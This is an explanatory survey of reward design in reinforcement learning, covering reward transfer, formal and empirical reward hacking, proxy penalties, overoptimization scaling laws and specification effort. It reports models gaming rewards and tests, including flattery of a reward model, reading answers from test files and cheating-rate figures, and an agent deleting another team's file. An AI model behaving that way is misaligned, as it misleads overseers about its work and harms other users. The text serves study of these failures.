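Suppose the robot later encounters lava, which the designer never thought of. The training environment contains no lava, so every route there has a lava count of zero, and the weight of lava affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). Even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero, the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before it saw the written reward.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still drive through it. If it considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average will drive through the lava to avoid a detour that lowers the reward by 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample a set of possible weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the trajectory with the best worst-case value. Here the worst case is −10 for the lava and −0.4 for the detour, so the robot goes around.

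"Inverse Reward Design" tests whether a reward still works in a new environment using Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but the designer had not thought about it. In another, two sensors always agreed during training, but on the test maps one sensor's readings for lava resembled those for the target and the other's resembled those for grass. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written.

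In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer had fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design still worked about as well. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Inverse reward design then had to find weights for the 50 numbers that matched behaviour based on the labels, and the labels are not a weighted sum of those numbers.

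The method also has limits outside the experiments. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask the designer in such cases. The inference requires solving many planning problems, and the true reward must be close to a weighted sum of the chosen features. The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each trajectory with, such as staying where it is or matching its behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that comparing with training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, but they expect the best choice to vary.

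In the published NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one reviewer asked how to handle the prior belief P(w). The prior matters a great deal in the lava example because the robot has no other information about lava. If the prior gave almost no probability to unknown terrain being harmful, the robot would probably drive into the lava. Another reviewer wanted to see a real task with a reward written by a person.

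Booth and colleagues regard their study of experts as evidence for the approach, since many of the experts' rewards were valid on some layouts and invalid on others. With food three steps away, an agent fetches it whether the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is 0.3 or −1. A robot using this approach would therefore not take the 0.3 literally when the food was nine steps away. But 17% of the experts' rewards were invalid even with food and water in adjacent corners, so the approach's main assumption sometimes fails.

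*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the algorithm infers a common reward that would explain them all. On the Hungry-Thirsty grid, a designer could write one reward for adjacent corners and another for opposite ones, without finding four numbers that suit both.

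### Tests of transfer in 2025 and 2026

Some rewards still work when the environment changes. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes a reward learned in Lunar Lander without wind. Agents trained on that reward with wind added still landed well. This is encouraging, but wind changes only how the lander moves, not the goal.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested transfer more severely and publicly registered the main predictions in advance. A search algorithm used two small grid-world tasks with keys, doors and boxes to tune a bonus for four events: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Metoyer then trained agents on a third such task and measured their success rate averaged over the whole of training.

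On the new task, agents with the tuned bonus averaged 0.457, compared with 0.004 for agents that had only the task's own reward. However, only 4 of 20 agents with the tuned bonus learned to solve the task reliably. All 20 agents did so with a hand-designed bonus for exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door, and their average was 0.768. General bonuses transferred, but knowing which events mattered in the new environment helped more.

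Metoyer then added one action to one of the original tasks. The action immediately gave the agent all the bonus it could earn in an episode, about 0.64. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents without any bonus. Because the total bonus was limited, the best policy still included solving the task after using the new action once, but the agents rarely learned it. The search could not guard against this action because it was not available during the search.

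Methods for designing rewards can also fail to transfer. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 choices that such methods make, such as showing the language model the environment's source code. Only four clearly helped across nine tasks and up to three methods. The study also measured the EPIC distance between generated rewards and the benchmarks' own rewards. This distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another), so similarity to the benchmark's reward did not predict how well agents would learn from a generated reward.

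Whether a reward works depends most on the learner when the learner is a language model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In Llama and OLMo models, random rewards improved accuracy little or reduced it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and again found gains for the Qwen model and eventual losses for a Llama model.

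A random reward carries no information about the task, so the gain must come from the model and the training procedure. One explanation is that clipping, a feature of the algorithm, strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly completed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and the gains largely disappeared on a newer exam. A third explanation is that stronger models benefit more. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

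A reward's effect also depends on the training prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards improved Qwen models when the prompts covered a narrow range. In an OLMo model trained on 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards destroyed performance on a mathematics test but left general knowledge intact. When the prompts covered a broad range, random rewards damaged OLMo models' performance generally.

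*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated the effect of the learner by comparing two versions of one OLMo model, saved 5 billion tokens apart after almost 3.9 trillion tokens of training. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, yet the later version gained more on average and its results varied more. A rise in one model's score is therefore weak evidence that the reward was good. To check, researchers can train the same model on random rewards and try the original reward on a model from another family.

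## Whether the intended behaviour survives stronger optimisation

A reward can also fail because the agent gets better at earning it, even if the environment and the algorithm stay the same. A proxy reward may agree with the true task metric on everything an unskilled agent does, but disagree on behaviour that only a skilled agent discovers. The agent can then score well on the proxy while doing badly on the true metric, which is called reward hacking. It is hard to foresee because both scores may rise for most of training before the true one falls.

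### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out this failure completely. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that improves the policy on one can never make it worse on the other. One reward may still be indifferent where the other has a preference.

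Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Any set the proxy prefers includes at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and leaving out the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together.

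The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another cleans all three rooms on one day in six and does nothing on other days. The first averages 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. The second averages 0.5 on the true reward and 0.33 on the proxy, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is easiest for agents that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies:

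1. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mixing these two policies in different proportions produces every return between the worst and the best. Any policy π therefore has the same true return as some mixture, and the same proxy return as some mixture.
3. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards are hackable.
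4. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every π, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

The robot that cleans only the kitchen earns the same true reward as a mixture that cleans everything with probability 1/3, and the same proxy reward as a mixture that cleans everything with probability 0. The robot that cleans on one day in six is the mixture halfway between these two.

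Many agents cannot toss such a coin because they choose each action from the current state alone. For these agents, the proof uses the fact that expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, as in Abel and colleagues' test. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which visits should change to increase return. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

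This argument applies even when the policy can vary only a little, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help. The theorem still holds for the policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that are almost deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, such as all deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But most learning algorithms adjust probabilities continuously, so they don't stay within a finite set.

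### Why almost every reward fails this test

A test that nearly every reward fails is of little use for choosing between rewards. The best dense reward on the Hungry-Thirsty grid, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], fails it even though it trained better agents than the sparse one. Suppose one agent eats once and then stays hungry and thirsty for the other 199 steps, while another drinks throughout and never eats. Their undiscounted dense returns are about −9.5 and −2, so the dense reward ranks the agent that never eats higher, while the sparse reward ranks it lower. This disagreement makes the pair of rewards hackable, but a designer has no reason to care how a reward ranks two agents that both perform so badly.

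Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats both kinds of disagreement alike, but a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return is usually harmless because an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to find it. They suggest counting a disagreement only if the loss exceeds some threshold, or weighting each one by how likely training is to encounter it. The STARC distance described earlier similarly bounds the size of the loss.

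They also conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem because, as they point out, a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The theorem shows that a designer can't make a reward safe just by leaving out minor details. Safety has to come from limiting which policies the agent can reach or how far it optimises.

### Four environments and nine proxies

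In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often reward hacking happens as agents improve. They used a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of error. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained agents on each proxy using neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

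| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commuting time | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | too little weight on health | no |
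| Pandemic | no political cost | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| Riverraid | survival without shooting instead of the game score | no |
| Diabetes | health risk instead of the cost of treatment | yes, but not suddenly |

The speed proxy shows how a sudden fall can happen. The agent controls a car that has to join a busy motorway from a side road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the side road. Suppose 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second if nobody merges, and all 21 drive at 20 if the car does. Stopping then raises the average speed from 20 to 23.8, but the people in the stopped car never arrive. Merging slightly less gains little, so the agent's behaviour changes all at once, and the trend among smaller networks does not predict the change.

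Like larger networks, longer training and finer control over actions could cause problems. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement was harmless as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic simulator, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

Whether the agent in the diabetes experiment failed depends on whose interests count as the true reward. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, so they judged that an agent had failed when it gave more insulin to lower the risk of a dangerous episode. In later experiments with the same simulator, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan made the patient's health the true reward and the cost of treatment the proxy.

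Proxies that seem reasonable can also cause these failures. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true returns were usually positively correlated, even among trajectories from agents that had hacked the reward. The exception was the speed proxy on the motorway.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy reward because it tracks what they want across some familiar range of behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. The paper represents that behaviour by a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

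The negative of the true reward therefore doesn't count as a proxy, and a merely mediocre policy doesn't count as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one based on unhackable pairs. Unlike that definition, it allows some imperfect rewards to pass. However, what counts as hacking depends on the base policy. If the base policy is very bad, even a poor agent will do better than it and won't count as hacking.

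Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer, and the proxy is too fond of flattery.

| Answer | Share of the base model's answers | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering but false | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is high, at 0.83, because flattering answers are rare. The base model has an average true reward of 0.48. A model that maximises the proxy flatters every time and has a true reward of −1, so the proxy is hackable despite the correlation.

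### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Hacking of this kind takes the agent to states and actions that the base policy rarely visits, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise it for going there. They compare policies by their occupancy measure μ, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The χ² divergence between a new policy and the base policy is the sum of μ_new²/μ_base over all combinations, minus 1. They prove that

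true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The new policy may not do anything that the base policy never does.

For a chatbot that always gives helpful answers, the proxy gain is 0.94 and χ² is 1.04. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.0. For a chatbot that always flatters, the proxy gain is 2.87, but χ² is 99, which makes the bracketed term in the bound −2.6. Training on the bracketed term instead of the proxy alone favours the helpful chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend this χ² penalty, which shrinks as the correlation rises because a better proxy can be trusted more.

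Developers of language models already penalise a new policy for moving away from the original, but they usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows slowly for rare behaviour. If the original policy gave the flattering answer with a probability of one in a million, a new policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of 13.8, while the square root of χ² would be 1,000.

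The usual penalty also compares only the probabilities of actions in each state, not the states those actions lead to. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is almost identical to the base policy by this measure. But the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this drift because it also compares the glucose levels the two policies reach.

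Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings: three of Pan and colleagues' environments, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on a learned reward. The table gives the median true return (higher is better).

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
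| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

(For a language model that gives a single answer, penalising occupancy and penalising actions amount to the same thing, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters in the last row.)

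Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. With the χ² penalty on occupancy, every agent did better than the base policy. This penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought in the traffic and diabetes simulators, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. A penalty for departing from the base policy can't help much when the best policy is very different from it. For each method, the table uses the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, so a designer without access to the true reward would probably do worse.

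### Training against the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these. The worst-case gain turns out to be

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

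where G is the proxy gain from the previous formula. In the chatbot example, this guarantees the helpful model a gain of 0.57 instead of 0.46. For the flattering model it gives −2.85, which is exactly what that model loses under the true reward in the table.

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments. In the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and language-model environments, their agents had competitive true returns and better worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since they trained their agents to maximise the worst case. They also ran a more independent test with 1,000 randomly chosen rewards that fitted the assumed correlation. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, their agents' returns were higher on average and less variable over a wide range of correlations.

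They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. Occupancy is hard to calculate, so both methods estimate it with a second neural network. The original implementation trained this network too little, and agents still reached situations that the base policy never visited. Training the network for longer reduced the problem.

Both methods need a value for r, which the designer can't measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. In a second version of their method, the designer lists the features that the true reward may depend on. This gave better results when the list was right, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

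### How much optimisation a reward model can take

A designer who can't repair the proxy can still stop optimising before it fails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this failure occurs in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model.

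The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. With d as the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how fast the benefit wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows the gold reward for α = 1 and two values of β.

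| Answers to choose from, n | KL in nats | d | R with β = 0.1 | R with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 2.50 | −1.25 |

With β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, or 25 nats. This would take about 200 billion answers per question, so a designer using best-of-n would never reach it. With β = 0.25, the peak comes at 147 answers, and choosing from 60,000 loses a third of the peak gain. At n = 10 the two curves are close together, so a test with few answers would hardly distinguish the good proxy from the bad one.

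Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, the largest number they tested. The last row of the table is therefore an extrapolation. Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing.

The simplest kind of random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so more optimisation still helps. The fall must come from noise with a different distribution or from errors of another kind, such as a type of answer that the proxy consistently overrates.

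For reinforcement learning, the formula that best fit the gold reward was d(α − β log d). The agent moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a designer can't use a KL limit found with best-of-n for reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimising the proxy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploit a proxy more, so model size alone doesn't predict reward hacking.

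*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well, so the curve's rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. However good the learning method, the most it can do is pick the best of those 2M, and the best of that many random draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Only some answers in the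 data are relevant to a given question. If that share is p, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Ten times as much data therefore justifies at most about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

The experiments used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold reward for each proxy closely followed a straight line in √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't always distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly worse than √log M with clean labels and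 slightly better with noisy ones.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a reward model that learns that one false answer is bad usually learns something about similar answers. The close fit suggests that this matters less than one might expect, but so far the fit is based on comparisons made by a model instead of people. Gold reward models also have faults, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack theirs too.

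### Why low test error does not guarantee low regret

Developers usually test a learned reward on examples like those it was trained on. The average error in such a test is a poor predictor of regret, because an agent trained with that reward may behave quite differently from the examples.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one strange type, which makes up 1 in 100,000 answers in the data. The true reward of this type is −5, but the model gives it 5. The average error is 10/100,000 = 0.0001, and a test with 10,000 random answers has a 90% chance of including none of the strange ones. If the best ordinary answer has a true reward of 1, an agent that maximises the learned reward will always give the strange answer, and its regret is 6.

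A simple bound shows what the designer would need to know. Let ε be the average error on the data, and let C be the largest factor by which either the best policy or the trained policy uses some answer more often than the data does. For each policy, the learned and true returns then differ by at most Cε. The trained policy has at least as high a learned return as the best policy, so

regret ≤ 2Cε.

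In the example, C is 100,000 and the bound is 20. A small ε guarantees a small regret only if C is also small, which requires the data to already include plenty of whatever the trained agent ends up doing. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related point about correlation. A learned reward that predicts new examples of the same kind well should qualify as a correlated proxy, which can still be hackable.

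Even a small reward error in a state that the data covers well can greatly reduce the true reward if the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example with a goal that has a large reward M and a stepping stone on the way to it. The proxy wrongly gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If that takes about 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns roughly M/100 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns M/20 per step. The agent therefore never goes to the goal and gets none of the true reward, even though the proxy is wrong in only one state, by 5% of the largest reward.

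### Language models and checks that miss mistakes

Automatic checks can be hacked too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which the proxy reward tracks real quality early in training but later stops doing so on unfamiliar outputs.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a controlled task in which a language model has to make a series of replacements. An answer is correct only if every replacement is right, but the reward check covers only the last pair, so it passes every correct answer and any wrong answer whose last pair is right. The experiment records correctness separately from reward, which makes it possible to distinguish a rise in reward from a rise in correct answers.

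To see what such a check can do in a simplified case, suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct, 15% are wrong but pass the check, and 80% fail it. Each type of answer has one adjustable parameter, which changes by the same rule as in the earlier example of excellent and mediocre answers.

| Stage of training | Answers that pass | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5% |
| Most correct answers | 64% | 9% |
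| Later | 96% | 5% |
| Later still | 99% | 2% |

At first, both types of answer that pass the check become more common, because they replace answers that fail. But the wrong type started out three times as common as the correct one, so training strengthens it faster and it eventually replaces the correct answers. If the starting shares were swapped, the same check would produce a model that is correct 97% of the time. Whether a faulty check does harm therefore depends partly on what the model already tends to do. Real models share parameters between answers, so learning to get the last pair right might also help with the others.

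Finished models can pass far more tasks than they solve as intended. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 language models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

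The security company Gray Swan compares how often current models cheat at ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

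| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least. This does not refute Pan and colleagues, who kept the proxy fixed while they made agents more capable, whereas companies change their models, rewards and safety training all at once. The low rates show that capable models don't have to cheat often, but not that a fixed, faulty reward becomes safer as the agent improves.

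These rates measure how models behave in tests, not the quality of any reward. Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than exploiting a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A model might do this because its training reward did not account for side effects, it misunderstood the request, or it had never met a similar situation. To find out whether the reward caused the behaviour, researchers would have to retrain the same model with a different reward and compare the two.

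## The knowledge and labour a specification demands

The last of the four criteria is how much knowledge and work it takes to write a specification. Remedies for reward hacking usually require the designer to supply something extra, such as a trusted base policy, an estimate of how well the proxy tracks the true reward, or a list of the features that matter. *CfP* (Edwards, 2018), a call for papers for a workshop on goals in reinforcement learning, describes designers who have a goal in mind but must reverse-engineer a reward that will probably lead to it, which is especially hard for non-experts.

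### What a designer has to know

Designers need to know which outcomes they want and how to weigh them against each other. They may also need to know how to bring those outcomes about, how the environment works, and how the learning algorithm will respond to the reward. On the Hungry-Thirsty grid, for example, the designer cares only about the agent's hunger, but may also need to know that the agent can reduce it by drinking before going to the food, that thirst prevents eating, and what size of thirst penalty works best with the chosen learning algorithm.

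Only the desired outcome has to come from the people the task is for. An engineer or an agent can in principle discover the other knowledge a specification needs by experiment. That knowledge also goes out of date sooner, because the environment or the algorithm may change while the designer's aim stays the same.

Sensors or code must also be able to detect whatever the specification refers to. A reward for holding a cup gently is useless on a robot that can't measure force.

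### Six ways to specify a button press

*Meta-World* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, includes pressing a button. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues trained robots on this task with up to 5,000 comparisons between clips. They also learned a reward for it from 50 demonstrations. The table shows what six kinds of specification require.

| Specification | What a person supplies | What sensors or code must provide |
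|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | a definition of "pressed" | whether the button is down |
| Shaped reward | the steps towards a press, with distances and weights | positions of the gripper and button at every moment |
| Goal image | a picture of the pressed button | a camera view in which a press is visible |
| Demonstrations | 50 successful presses | a recording of the arm and the button |
| Preferences | up to 5,000 comparisons | clips that a person can judge |
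| Checking program | a test for every condition that matters | a record of the facts it tests |

The shaped reward requires the most knowledge. *PrefCLM* (2024) prints the code that experts wrote for this task, which amounts to

reward = 2 · H(g, near) + 8 · pressed.

"Near" is 1 when the gripper is within 5 centimetres of the button and falls as it moves farther away. "Pressed" is 1 when the button is within 5 millimetres of its final position, and this term counts only once the gripper is near. The value g is how far open the gripper is, and H is high only if both its inputs are high. To write this, the designer has to know that the arm should approach first, what the gripper should look like when it arrives, and which weights will make the agent press the button instead of hovering beside it.

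A designer must also choose the scale of the rewards and can't work out the right one from the task alone. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes how a second set of expert rewards replaced the benchmark's first. For the same task of picking up and placing an object, the old reward rose from just below zero to about 1,200, while the new one runs from 0 to 10.

A simulator provides exact positions without extra work, but a real robot doesn't. *MELD* (2020) notes that a reward based on distance to the target usually isn't available in the real world, because the information is hard or impossible to obtain. For their experiments with a real arm, Cao and colleagues attached a printed marker to the block the arm had to move and tracked the marker with calibrated cameras.

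People who specify a goal with an image don't have to specify distances or weights. *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (2017) even trains agents on goals that people specify in a different form from the agent's own observations. But if the task is to press a button, the images before and after the press may be almost identical, because the button moves only a short way. A goal image also can't show which other things in view matter.

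Demonstrations show the robot how to do a task, so nobody has to describe it. But somebody must be able to do the task, and the resulting reward is unreliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover. When Cao and colleagues retrained a reward learned from demonstrations of a button-press task on preferences, robots succeeded only 20% of the time.

Each comparison between two clips requires little expertise, but a task can require many comparisons. According to *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), earlier methods needed up to 50,000 to solve some Meta-World tasks. At ten seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 139 hours. A script with access to the true reward gave the answers, so no person did this work. The paper's method first trains the reward model on other tasks, which cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 20 on every task tested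 except the button press.

Cao and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons needed by starting from a rough guess at the reward and using the comparisons only to learn a correction. The guess can be a few distances chosen by a person, a reward function written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. With a tenth of the usual comparisons, robots that started from either of the first two still succeeded at least 85% of the time, while those without a guess fell below 60%. The guess also helped in a test with real people, in which five volunteers gave 400 answers on a window-opening task. However, the volunteers could see a total reward above each clip, which is more help than most people would have.

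A checking program can test conditions on the whole attempt. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) presents SPECTRL, a tool that turns such conditions into a reward. For the button, a user could write "achieve (reach the button; press it) ensuring (avoid the obstacle)" and supply a yes-or-no test for each part. To give partial credit, SPECTRL also needs a function that measures how close each condition is to holding, such as 1 minus the distance. The user no longer has to balance the parts or track which are complete, but still has to think of every condition. For example, a program that tests only whether the button is down will also accept a robot that has smashed it.

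### Measuring the demand

The most obvious measure is time. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of an agent in sessions of about an hour. Session time doesn't include what participants learned beforehand or the work others did for them. For example, Muslimani and colleagues report that the people who tuned a landing reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient relied on the judgements of an expert who had reviewed 148 pairs of clips.

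Many studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *CRED* (2026), which compares ways of choosing which preferences to ask about, reports a median workload of 1.83 for its own method and 2.33 and 2.67 for two others. Studies use different scales, so these scores can't be compared with those from other experiments. Easy tasks can hide differences in workload. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee. They found the work light under every condition, and the study detected only a trend in workload.

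Labels are easy to count, but some take more effort than others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used clips of up to 200 steps because people couldn't judge behaviour properly from 50-step clips. Researchers can also measure the share of people who write a correct specification. Of these measures, only this one shows whether the work succeeded, but it requires a task with a known right answer.

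### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) used all of these measures except the number of labels. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half watched videos of a robot and wrote specifications that would produce the same behaviour. The other half read specifications and predicted the behaviour. The tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that needed charging.

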